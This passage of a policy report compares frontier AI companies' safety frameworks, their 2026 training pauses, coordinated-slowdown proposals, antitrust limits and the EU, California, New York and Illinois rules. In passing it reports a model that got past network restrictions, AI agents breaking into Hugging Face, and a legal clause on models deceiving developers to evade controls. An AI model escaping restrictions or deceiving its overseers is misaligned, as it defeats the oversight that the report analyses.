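The second company would have nearly doubled the danger of a model escaping, so a rival's carelessness is a much poorer excuse for weak controls on a model that might escape than for weak filters against misuse.

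The example omits one part of Anthropic's argument about a lone pause, which is that a careful company may reduce the harm its rivals do. Suppose Company A stays at the frontier and develops safeguards that B adopts, reducing the harm from B's release from 100 to 80. If A's own release adds 10, the total is 90, compared with 100 if A dropped out. The argument holds whenever A's presence prevents more harm than its release adds.

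But A's presence could also make B hurry. If that raised the harm from B's release to 110, the total from both would be 120, and A would have done better to stop. Amodei acknowledges this tension. He thinks a leading company can do more to pull others towards better practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices inadequate.

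Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Evidence that rivals copied Anthropic's safeguards would support the company, while evidence that they cut their testing to catch up with its releases would support its critics. A company that uses this argument to justify relaxing a protection should publish its estimate of both effects.

### The pauses of 2026

After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors didn't, it and OpenAI both stopped or delayed work several times. Some of these pauses followed from a written rule much more clearly than others.

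| Pause | Length | Reason given | Did the published framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops some work on Astra, August | Until the work met stricter controls | Could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Largely, because Critical models need safeguards during development |
| OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | 11 days | A model got past network restrictions | Perhaps, but no rule covers such an incident directly |
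| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | No fixed end | More time needed to meet safety standards | Unclear |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments, summer | Several weeks | Models' behaviour and weak isolation | No specific rule |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model, November | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment | Apparently not |

The Astra decision in August is the best evidence that a framework can restrain a company, because it followed from the rule for Critical models. Managers still had to decide what the rule required, and they chose to act before confirming the rating.

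The later decisions are harder to trace to the framework. OpenAI is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra under safety standards that now include practices outside the framework. The Critical rule might also have justified the September halt if the models' safeguards were inadequate. In both cases, the company's managers had to interpret the general requirement for adequate safeguards.

OpenAI says the pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company presents the pause as an example of a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. So a company may pause even when this puts it at a disadvantage, which counts against the simplest version of the two-company example.

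Anthropic's delay looks more voluntary. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei explains that the company decided to require better alignment and security than it had, and moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He says no incident prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

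Anthropic's policy may have forced the delay, but the dates count against this explanation. The company announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, and Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, describes it as having activated part of its policy. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, two weeks before it announced the finding. The managers may have expected the finding, but they had already decided on a delay.

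Eadicicco (2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its protections can keep up. Tech Trenches reports that the pause applies to some newer models until the filters against misuse improve. It adds that Anthropic had released Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in the previous ten weeks, so the company had new products to sell during the pause.

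Companies can pause without a written promise, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model nine months after it gave up its promise. Such a pause can protect the public as well as one that a document requires, but the company can end it whenever it likes. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

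A voluntary pause is also harder for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see training begin, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. It still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk gives investors some reason to trust the delay, but it doesn't help rivals know when Anthropic will start again.

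People also disagree about how much the delay will achieve. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model he used gives a slightly low figure. The estimate is small partly because Anthropic will continue its other research and can use what it learns when training begins.

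The two men are measuring different things. Amodei says the time is mainly for protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment, and six weeks of work by a hundred extra people could help with both even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same day. But two or three days will hardly help if the aim is to give governments and other researchers time to prepare.

Lifland thinks another of Anthropic's experiments could matter more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Safety work is exempt, so the company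 would also have to distinguish honestly between safety research and capabilities research.

### Calls to slow down together

If each company fears losing ground by stopping alone, the obvious remedy is for them to slow down together. Several people who run or criticise the leading companies called for this in 2026, but they set different conditions.

| Who | What they propose | What they say it depends on |
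|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slower progress, without halting training | Government support for industry coordination, and checks by embedded evaluators |
| Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Shared limits that rise as safety methods improve | Common standards that developers apply consistently |
| Lifland and colleagues | Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown | China's willingness to agree; otherwise, resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead |

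In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little about alignment from the models of the time. He came to favour slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment.

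He also says the companies can't agree on a pace among themselves because some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so a government would have to permit or require such an agreement. The embedded evaluators would then check whether companies were keeping to it, providing the assurance that both companies in the invented example lacked.

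Altman and Brockman want common standards so that taking more precautions does not put a developer behind. InfoCom reports that they leave open how to enforce the standards and what role governments might play. Until somebody settles those questions, a company that follows the standards could still lose ground to one that ignores them.

China is the main point of disagreement. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay to the whole American frontier would use up about 12% to 23% of that lead, and a year's delay would use up all of it. He therefore wants to slow down while restricting exports of advanced chips, and considers a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable".

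Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants a pause first, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei would need to show that a year or two is enough to make advanced AI safe, while Lifland would need to show that China would respond to an American pause by negotiating rather than catching up.

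Amodei has other objections to a pause besides China. He thinks AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi asks whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would show how much of his opposition comes from fear of losing the race.

### Telling learning from weakening

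Companies should sometimes relax a rule, for example when a threshold catches harmless models or a new safeguard can replace two old ones. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily distinguish such weakening from legitimate adaptation unless the company publishes a change log and explains its reasons.

Anthropic has started to keep such records. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of former safety goals and explains why the company removed them. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic reports that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties that had run from April to September. The page gives this as the reason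 for removing the goal, although the evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

A log of changes is less informative when a company changes a threshold. Anthropic's August risk report listed updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Readers can see from the list that the thresholds changed, but a new threshold can be both clearer than the old one and easier to stay below.

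Companies could settle many such cases by applying the old and new versions of a rule to the same models. Suppose the old threshold would have caught three of a company's last ten models and the new one catches only one. The company would then have to explain why the new threshold excludes the other two. If later tests had shown that those models could not do the dangerous task, the change would reflect something the company had learned about the threshold. If the company had no new evidence about the models and pointed only to a rival's release, it would have weakened the rule. METR or another evaluator with access to the test results could repeat the comparison.

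By this standard, Anthropic's decision on pausing weakened its commitments, even though the company explained the decision openly. Anthropic had learned that it could not meet some requirements alone and that others had not followed its example, but not that a model without adequate safeguards was less dangerous than it had thought in 2023. Its new risk reports may make that danger easier to see, but they don't oblige the company to pause.

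## Other reasons the companies' frameworks differ

The frameworks also differ because the companies sell different products, make decisions in different ways, answer to different governments and can't tell each other everything they know. Competition can explain why a company weakens a promise, but not why Cohere's framework covers malware and insecure code while Google DeepMind's covers models that work against their developers.

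### Open weights and specialised products

A company that hosts its model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers can send requests but can't change the model. If a company releases open weights instead, anyone can download the model, alter it and run it privately, and the company can't recall the copies or see what people do with them.

Most of the safeguards in the frameworks depend on the developer hosting the model. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that the classifiers and monitors around a hosted model don't constrain a downloaded one, and that users can cheaply remove trained refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. Securing the weights against theft also serves no purpose once the developer has published them.

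An open-weight developer therefore depends heavily on its decision to release a model, which it can't reverse, so it needs a larger safety margin. In an earlier invented example, a test score of 80% meant that a model was dangerous, and the company acted at 65% because scores could rise by 15 points before the next round of tests. If outsiders with better tools could raise a released model's score by 25 points over the following years, an open-weight developer would have to hold the model back at 55%, so two companies could publish different thresholds while accepting the same risk.

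Mistral, a French company that releases many open-weight models, came last in the Future of Life Institute's July index. According to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, the company responded that the index suits closed models and penalises open-weight ones. Mistral argued that its customers decide how to calibrate and deploy a model, and can build the controls that their own setting needs. It also said that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

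The complaint is fair about part of the index. One of the 37 indicators measures how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, which an open-weight developer can hardly do. But open weights don't prevent a company from listing its risks, setting thresholds or naming the people who approve a release. Meta published a framework while releasing its Llama models openly. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also publish many open-weight models, and all three scored higher than Mistral. Customers' own controls also don't help when the customer wants to do harm.

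The beliefs of Mistral's leaders may explain its missing framework better than its products do, because a company that doubts the danger of frontier AI has little reason to write down when it would stop. The Future of Life Institute criticised Mistral's leaders for consistently downplaying the risks. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reports that the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described the American safety debate as a cover for his rivals' negligence and said that Mistral would not slow down.

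The companies' products may also explain why Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise harms in particular uses. METR lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code among the risks that Cohere covers. NVIDIA covers weapons and cyberattacks as well as large-scale discrimination, and its risk categories depend on a model's capabilities, its intended use and how autonomously it acts. This emphasis suits some customers, such as a bank that uses a model to screen loan applications, because that use is much more likely to lead to unlawful discrimination than to an epidemic.

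Cohere's products explain well what the company emphasises, but they don't adequately explain why it leaves out biological weapons altogether. The intended use of a general-purpose model doesn't limit what it can do for someone with other intentions. If Cohere's models are too weak to help with a biological weapon, the company could say so in a paragraph and publish the tests that support it.

### Old corporations and new institutions

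Microsoft and Amazon were large corporations long before they trained frontier models, and their frameworks draw on controls they already had. Microsoft places its framework under its ordinary corporate governance. If an Amazon model exceeds a critical threshold, the testers report it to the senior vice-president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Anthropic and OpenAI were much younger and built new bodies, including Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

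The companies with new bodies scored better on governance than Microsoft and Amazon. One possible reason is that the older companies left existing practices out of their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggest two others: frontier AI may need practices that ordinary corporate governance lacks, and companies with less capable models may face less outside pressure to publish the details.

Amazon's marks suggest that it carried over some existing practices but not others. Its framework is most detailed on security, where it already knew what to do from two decades of running a large cloud-computing business.

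Google DeepMind's framework is harder to explain by corporate structure. Version 2.0 named three councils with a role in reviewing its decisions, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google. Version 3.0 replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues lowered the framework's mark. The company was able to name the councils in version 2.0 and chose not to in version 3.0, whether or not they still exist.

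Companies outside the five leading developers earned 24 of the 65 best marks, perhaps because they face less pressure to deliver on their promises. That explanation is most convincing for promises that become expensive only with a powerful model. G42, for example, sets demanding targets for protecting its weights from skilled thieves, but it will have to pay for the strictest protections only if it trains a model worth that much security. Many of the other provisions that earned best marks cost little however capable the model is, and the leading developers do seem to have something to learn from these. NVIDIA, for example, holds regular safety drills, which OpenAI could start doing within weeks.

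Some provisions would need adjusting for a company that releases models more often. For example, G42's board sees test results at least every six months, while Anthropic released three models in ten weeks this autumn. Stelling and colleagues suggest comparing the strength of companies' promises with their documented practices, which would show whether companies that make strong promises keep them.

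Overall, a company's history explains where it assigns responsibility for AI risk, but much less about whether anyone independent checks the result, because most companies lack such checks, whether they are old or new.

### What rivals can and cannot share

A complete threat model for a biological attack would also show an attacker which steps are hardest and where an AI model helps most. Companies also keep some test results secret because they would show rivals how the companies build their models.

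The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, provides a private channel for some of this information. In March 2025 all of its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Its *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, improve safety protocols, and develop test datasets and guidance for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much each member contributes.

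The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony to Congress in June (Meserole, 2026). The other six companies with published frameworks (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI) are not members. Shared datasets could therefore make the members' tests more alike while leaving the other six companies further behind. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers.

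Competition law limits the agreements that rival companies can make. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. According to the legal publication Lawfare, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

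The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do together. If Anthropic told OpenAI about a new jailbreak, that would resemble sharing technical information about cyber threats, which American regulators said in 2014 was unlikely to raise concerns. The risk of testing each other's unreleased models is less certain, because the tests could reveal product plans. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may constrain such work, and notes that a joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 covered only models that were already public.

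An agreement to delay releases is riskier still. To be credible, a pause needs rules for when it starts, when it ends and who decides. Lawfare warns that an agreement that detailed could look like competitors coordinating when they release products. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that existing statutory protections are only partial.

Lawyers disagree about how much of a barrier this is in practice. An article in Just Security calls fear of antitrust law a central deterrent to cooperation, partly because in-house lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies. As an example, it says the Forum's members share information to detect distillation (training one model on another's answers) but have not discussed how to counter it. Its writers have an interest in the matter because they developed their own legislative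 proposal and their institute advised the sponsors of a bill that would protect such cooperation.

Current and former enforcers are less worried. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson suspects that the companies want to keep challengers out. OpenAI said in September that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

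The enforcers' assurances don't remove the risk, because private plaintiffs can sue too. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow progress. The bill, which two senators and two representatives introduced in July, would cover joint delays as well as shared information. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, and prove that they had acted in good faith and solely to address listed security risks.

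Antitrust law can help explain why the companies have no agreement to pause together and do little joint testing of unreleased models. It explains very little of the difference between their published frameworks, because a company can read a rival's framework online and copy a provision without making any agreement. The need to keep weapons information secret justifies vague threat models in biology, but a company could state how much risk it accepts, or who can stop a release, without helping an attacker.

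### China's different starting point

None of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had a published framework. The institute thinks their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. It describes leaving all planning for highly advanced AI to the government as "complete passivity". The companies do have safety practices. Z.ai has some procedures for responding to incidents, and Alibaba Cloud divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a separate security team.

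Frameworks also exist in China, but they come from a research laboratory and the state. Ziosi and colleagues list two from 2025. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote one with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. It resembles the Western companies' documents, with "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The other is guidance for the whole industry from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Neither is a promise by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai about its own models.

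A company that expects the state to set its limits gains little by announcing its own. State limits have one advantage over voluntary pledges, because a company can't drop them when a rival catches up. But foreigners, and probably most Chinese citizens, can't find out which capabilities would lead DeepSeek to withhold a new model.

Nationality is a good but incomplete explanation for which companies have published nothing. Three of the six Seoul signatories that SaferAI lists as having no framework are Chinese, but the other three come from France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Nationality explains little of the difference in scores among the companies that did publish. Nine of the twelve belong to American groups, and those nine score from 11% to 34%, compared with 8% to 34% for all twelve.

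### How much consistency is desirable

Some of these differences are worth keeping. Cohere and Anthropic serve different customers, and a rule written for one may be pointless for the other. The science is also unsettled, and Microsoft defends its descriptive thresholds as leaving flexibility while understanding of frontier risks develops. Uniformity can also spread a poor rule, as it would have if all twelve companies had adopted xAI's loose limit on dishonesty.

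Variety also lets companies try different methods, but they learn from each other's experiments only if they can compare the results. The results of twelve companies that use different tests, definitions of a novice and baselines cannot be compared. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that separate efforts can duplicate work and cause confusion about which practices apply where.

A common standard would make comparison possible and could set a floor that no company may fall below. It would also leave companies less room to choose the easiest test. Suppose that three respectable tests exist for a dangerous ability, and that each independently has a 20% chance of missing it. A company that runs all three and reports whichever one its model passes would wrongly clear a dangerous model this often:

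1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

If the company had to count a positive result on any of the tests, the chance of wrongly clearing the model would fall to 0.2³, or 0.8%. A single compulsory test would be a mistake, because every company would miss the same 20% of cases and developers would learn to train for that test. A better rule would require a common set of tests and let companies add their own.

How well these arguments apply depends on what the companies would have in common.

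| What is common | Example | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | All companies define "novice" alike and measure help against the tools of the same year | Comparison, with room to experiment | Companies can still act at different levels |
| Thresholds | All add protections once a model reaches the same measured ability | A floor, and less choice of tests if the tests are common too | May fix a poor method, and ignores how a company releases its model |
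| Outcomes | All keep the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack below the same level | A floor, with freedom to choose the means | Nobody can yet measure the result reliably |

Adopting common wording is the most justified step now, because it would make disagreements visible without limiting experimentation much. Agreeing on definitions also looks much less like limiting output than agreeing on release dates does. The companies that signed the White House accord in September have already promised to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

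Common thresholds are easiest to justify where one company's mistake could harm everyone, as with biological weapons. Setting a review date would reduce the risk of committing to a poor method too early. But a minimum standard that covered only American developers might not stay effective for long. Just Security reports Meserole's estimate that the American lead over foreign models has shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. The new model doesn't reliably inherit the original's safeguards.

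Requiring the same outcomes of every company would best suit the differences between their products, because a developer that hosts its models could rely on filters, while one that releases open weights could withhold its riskiest models. But the same outcome can require different thresholds. In the invented example, a single threshold of 65% would be too lenient for open-weight models, and one of 55% would hold back hosted models unnecessarily. Until the companies can measure outcomes, a common standard could set two thresholds for each danger, with the lower one for models that anyone can download.

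## Laws and standards that could make frameworks comparable

The European Union and three American states have made rules about safety frameworks, and in September 2026 the White House added a voluntary accord. Companies now have to write about many of the same subjects, which makes their frameworks easier to compare. But no government has yet set common thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and each company still decides how much risk to accept.

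### What each instrument requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as 2025 examples of such models. A company can meet those duties by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance in other ways.

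The Code has the most detailed requirements for a framework's contents. For each of the four risks that signatories have to assess, the company must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The framework must also describe the protections for each tier, estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and assign responsibility for the risks.

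Before releasing a model, a signatory estimates the probability and severity of each risk. It adds a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation or safeguards that users might defeat, and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. It then explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, so it resembles a safety case.

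The Code also addresses several of the governance gaps that SaferAI found. A company can satisfy the rules on responsibility if a board committee oversees the risks, an executive who doesn't run research or products monitors them, and internal auditors report to the board. Independent evaluators must test each new model unless it is no riskier than one already judged safe, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the model, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This goes well beyond what companies had volunteered, since SaferAI gave all twelve zero on committing not to interfere with outside findings.

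California requires less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds, protections, outside assessment, security, internal governance and the risks of internal use. The law defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

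A company covered by SB 53 must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It has to describe how it reviews its protections before deploying a model, but the law doesn't require it to hold the model back if the risk is too high. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, which the public can't see. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this confidentiality among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

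New York copied most of California's text. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten topics, but it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each one. New York is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to administer the law, and the companies will pay for it.

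The New York law originally had stricter penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

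Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July, as generally tracking the laws in California and New York. Unlike those laws, SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

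The White House accord has no legal force. Its signatories promised to meet regularly and establish safety standards.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What the company must write | Who sets the thresholds | Must outsiders check? | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most advanced general-purpose models | A framework with measurable tiers, and a report on each model | The company, which must justify them to the AI Office | Yes, by testing models, with exceptions | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In use; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August |
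| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | A framework on ten topics, and a risk summary for each new model | The company | No | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same ten topics, "in detail", and a similar summary | The company | No | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A similar framework and summary | The company | Yes, through annual audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
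| White House accord | Companies that signed | Safety standards, which the signatories promised to establish | The signatories | No legal duty | None | Signed in September 2026 |

### A common format without a common limit

The rules differ in how they would treat a vague framework. Suppose a company writes only that it "will apply appropriate safeguards if a model shows concerning biological abilities". This would fail under the EU's Code because nobody can measure "concerning". In California, the company could argue that it had described its approach. That argument would be harder to make in New York because the sentence contains no detail. In Illinois, an auditor would have to decide whether the sentence was good enough.

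None of the laws or standards sets a common risk tolerance. California, New York and Illinois come closest by defining catastrophic risk. In California and New York, it is a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition in the Illinois bill text begins the same way. But this definition only determines which risks a framework has to discuss, so a company that found a 1-in-100 chance of such an incident could publish its assessment, describe its protections and release the model.

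The EU's Code forbids a company to proceed when the risk is unacceptable, but each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. A company can also express its risk estimates in words, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" with a "high" impact, so two signatories could mean very different probabilities by "unlikely" and both comply. The AI Office would see both justifications mostly unredacted. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

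The Code is more specific about security. Every signatory must name the attackers its defences are meant to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state. The European Commission defines these outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Readers can therefore expect every signatory to aim to stop at least that attacker, unless its model is less capable than one anyone can already download. This requirement shows that a concrete common minimum is possible, but no other part of the Code sets one as concrete.

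Signatories also promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going beyond the practices that providers generally accept as best. If one company develops a better way to estimate risk, the AI Office could expect something similar from the rest. This could push companies towards SaferAI's peer ceiling of 54%, and eventually past it. The definition also lets companies dispute whether a rival's new method is better or would suit their own models.

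A company can take the headings of its safety framework from the law, but it still has to work out what to write under them. In a sample framework from November 2025, METR (2025) marked which passages came from the Code, which came from SB 53, and which came from neither. The example methods for identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and protecting against them came from neither.

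The state laws also leave out some developers. A company with $400 million in revenue would not have to publish a framework even if it trained a model as capable as OpenAI's. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need more legislation.

### The incentive to promise less

In California and New York, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which could make a vague framework safer for the company than a precise one. Suppose, with invented figures, that Company A promises 1,000 hours of outside testing before every release. It releases ten models in a year and falls short on three. In California it could owe up to $3 million. In New York, where later violations cost more, it could owe:

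$1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million

Company B promises only "appropriate" outside testing and does 100 hours for each model, less than Company A does. It might still owe no penalty, because a prosecutor would struggle to show that it had broken its promise.

The fines themselves are too small to worry the largest companies much. OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than $40 billion in August, so it takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Lawyers may still recommend cautious wording, because a proven breach can damage a company's reputation or help others sue it. The EU's penalties are a stronger reason for caution, because Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in revenue.

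The companies' documents give mixed evidence that they have responded in this way. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published one in May 2026. Keeping two documents lets a company put what the law requires in one and its more ambitious goals in the other. If only the compliance document counts as the company's legal framework, the company would not be fined for breaking that framework when it broke a promise in the other document.

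Two months after it published the compliance framework, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing fits the theory, but Anthropic gave other reasons. And if the legal risk came only from the compliance framework, removing a promise from the voluntary policy would have done little to reduce that risk.

Other changes made some frameworks less specific and others stricter or broader. Google DeepMind replaced the names of its review councils with "appropriate governance function" in September 2025, the month California's governor signed SB 53 but before the law took effect. In April 2026, Meta made its thresholds stricter and added loss of control to its list of risks. xAI's framework of June 2026 covers cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The EU's Code requires all three, so it may have encouraged xAI to include them.

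Researchers could test the theory more directly by comparing each company's last framework before SB 53 with its current one and counting how many firm commitments became tentative. SaferAI's method already distinguishes "we will" from "we may consider". The comparison should also include the compliance documents, because a company might have moved a commitment there from its framework.

The laws also include several provisions against vagueness. California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The ban also covers statements outside the compliance framework, so a company could be fined for claiming to follow its voluntary policy when it knew it did not. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

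Requiring minimum contents also makes frameworks easier to compare. OpenAI's compliance document, unlike its Preparedness Framework, covers harmful manipulation, but it defines no risk tiers for it. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks and allows other criteria only for additional risks that a company identifies. On a plain reading, the published document does not meet this requirement, although OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail in private. Without the Code, readers would have had no shared rule for judging the omission.

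Audits will help less if they check only whether a company did what it wrote. The law firms and Carahsoft describe the Illinois audit slightly differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to compliance with the Act's framework requirements, while Carahsoft refers to compliance with the framework itself. A framework that skips a required topic will fail if the auditor checks it against the Act, but Company B's "appropriate" testing will probably pass every year if the auditor only checks the company's conduct against its framework.

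The Code partly solves this problem by defining "appropriate". A measure has to be suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether it follows best practice or something more advanced. Company B would have to explain why 100 hours of testing was enough, which is harder than showing that it did some testing.

These laws do much less to stop a company from weakening a promise before breaking it. In California and New York, a company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Signatories to the Code must keep a changelog that explains each update. Anthropic would probably have satisfied these rules when it gave up its promise to pause, since it published the new policy and its reasons. A signatory to the Code that weakened its framework would also have to show that the new version was still state of the art, and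 the AI Office could challenge that.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall. Signatories to the Code should find it easier to answer information requests, because they have to keep descriptions of each model's architecture, tests and safeguards, and be able to produce a record of their main decisions on risk. The AI Office can ask for additional random samples from a company's tests, which would let it check whether a summary described the results fairly.

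The most prominent US action is California's pending lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The incident also shows how narrow SB 53's duty to report incidents is. Under the law, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently hurt nobody.

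An incident without injuries can still count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply to tests designed to produce such behaviour. Whether the break-in qualified would therefore depend on what the agents did to OpenAI's monitoring, which matters much less to Hugging Face than that someone entered its systems. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators deliberately chose to count some kinds of incident only if they cause actual harm.

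Under the EU's Code, a serious cybersecurity breach alone requires a report, and the rule covers a model's whole life, including development. The deadlines also vary.

| Instrument | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
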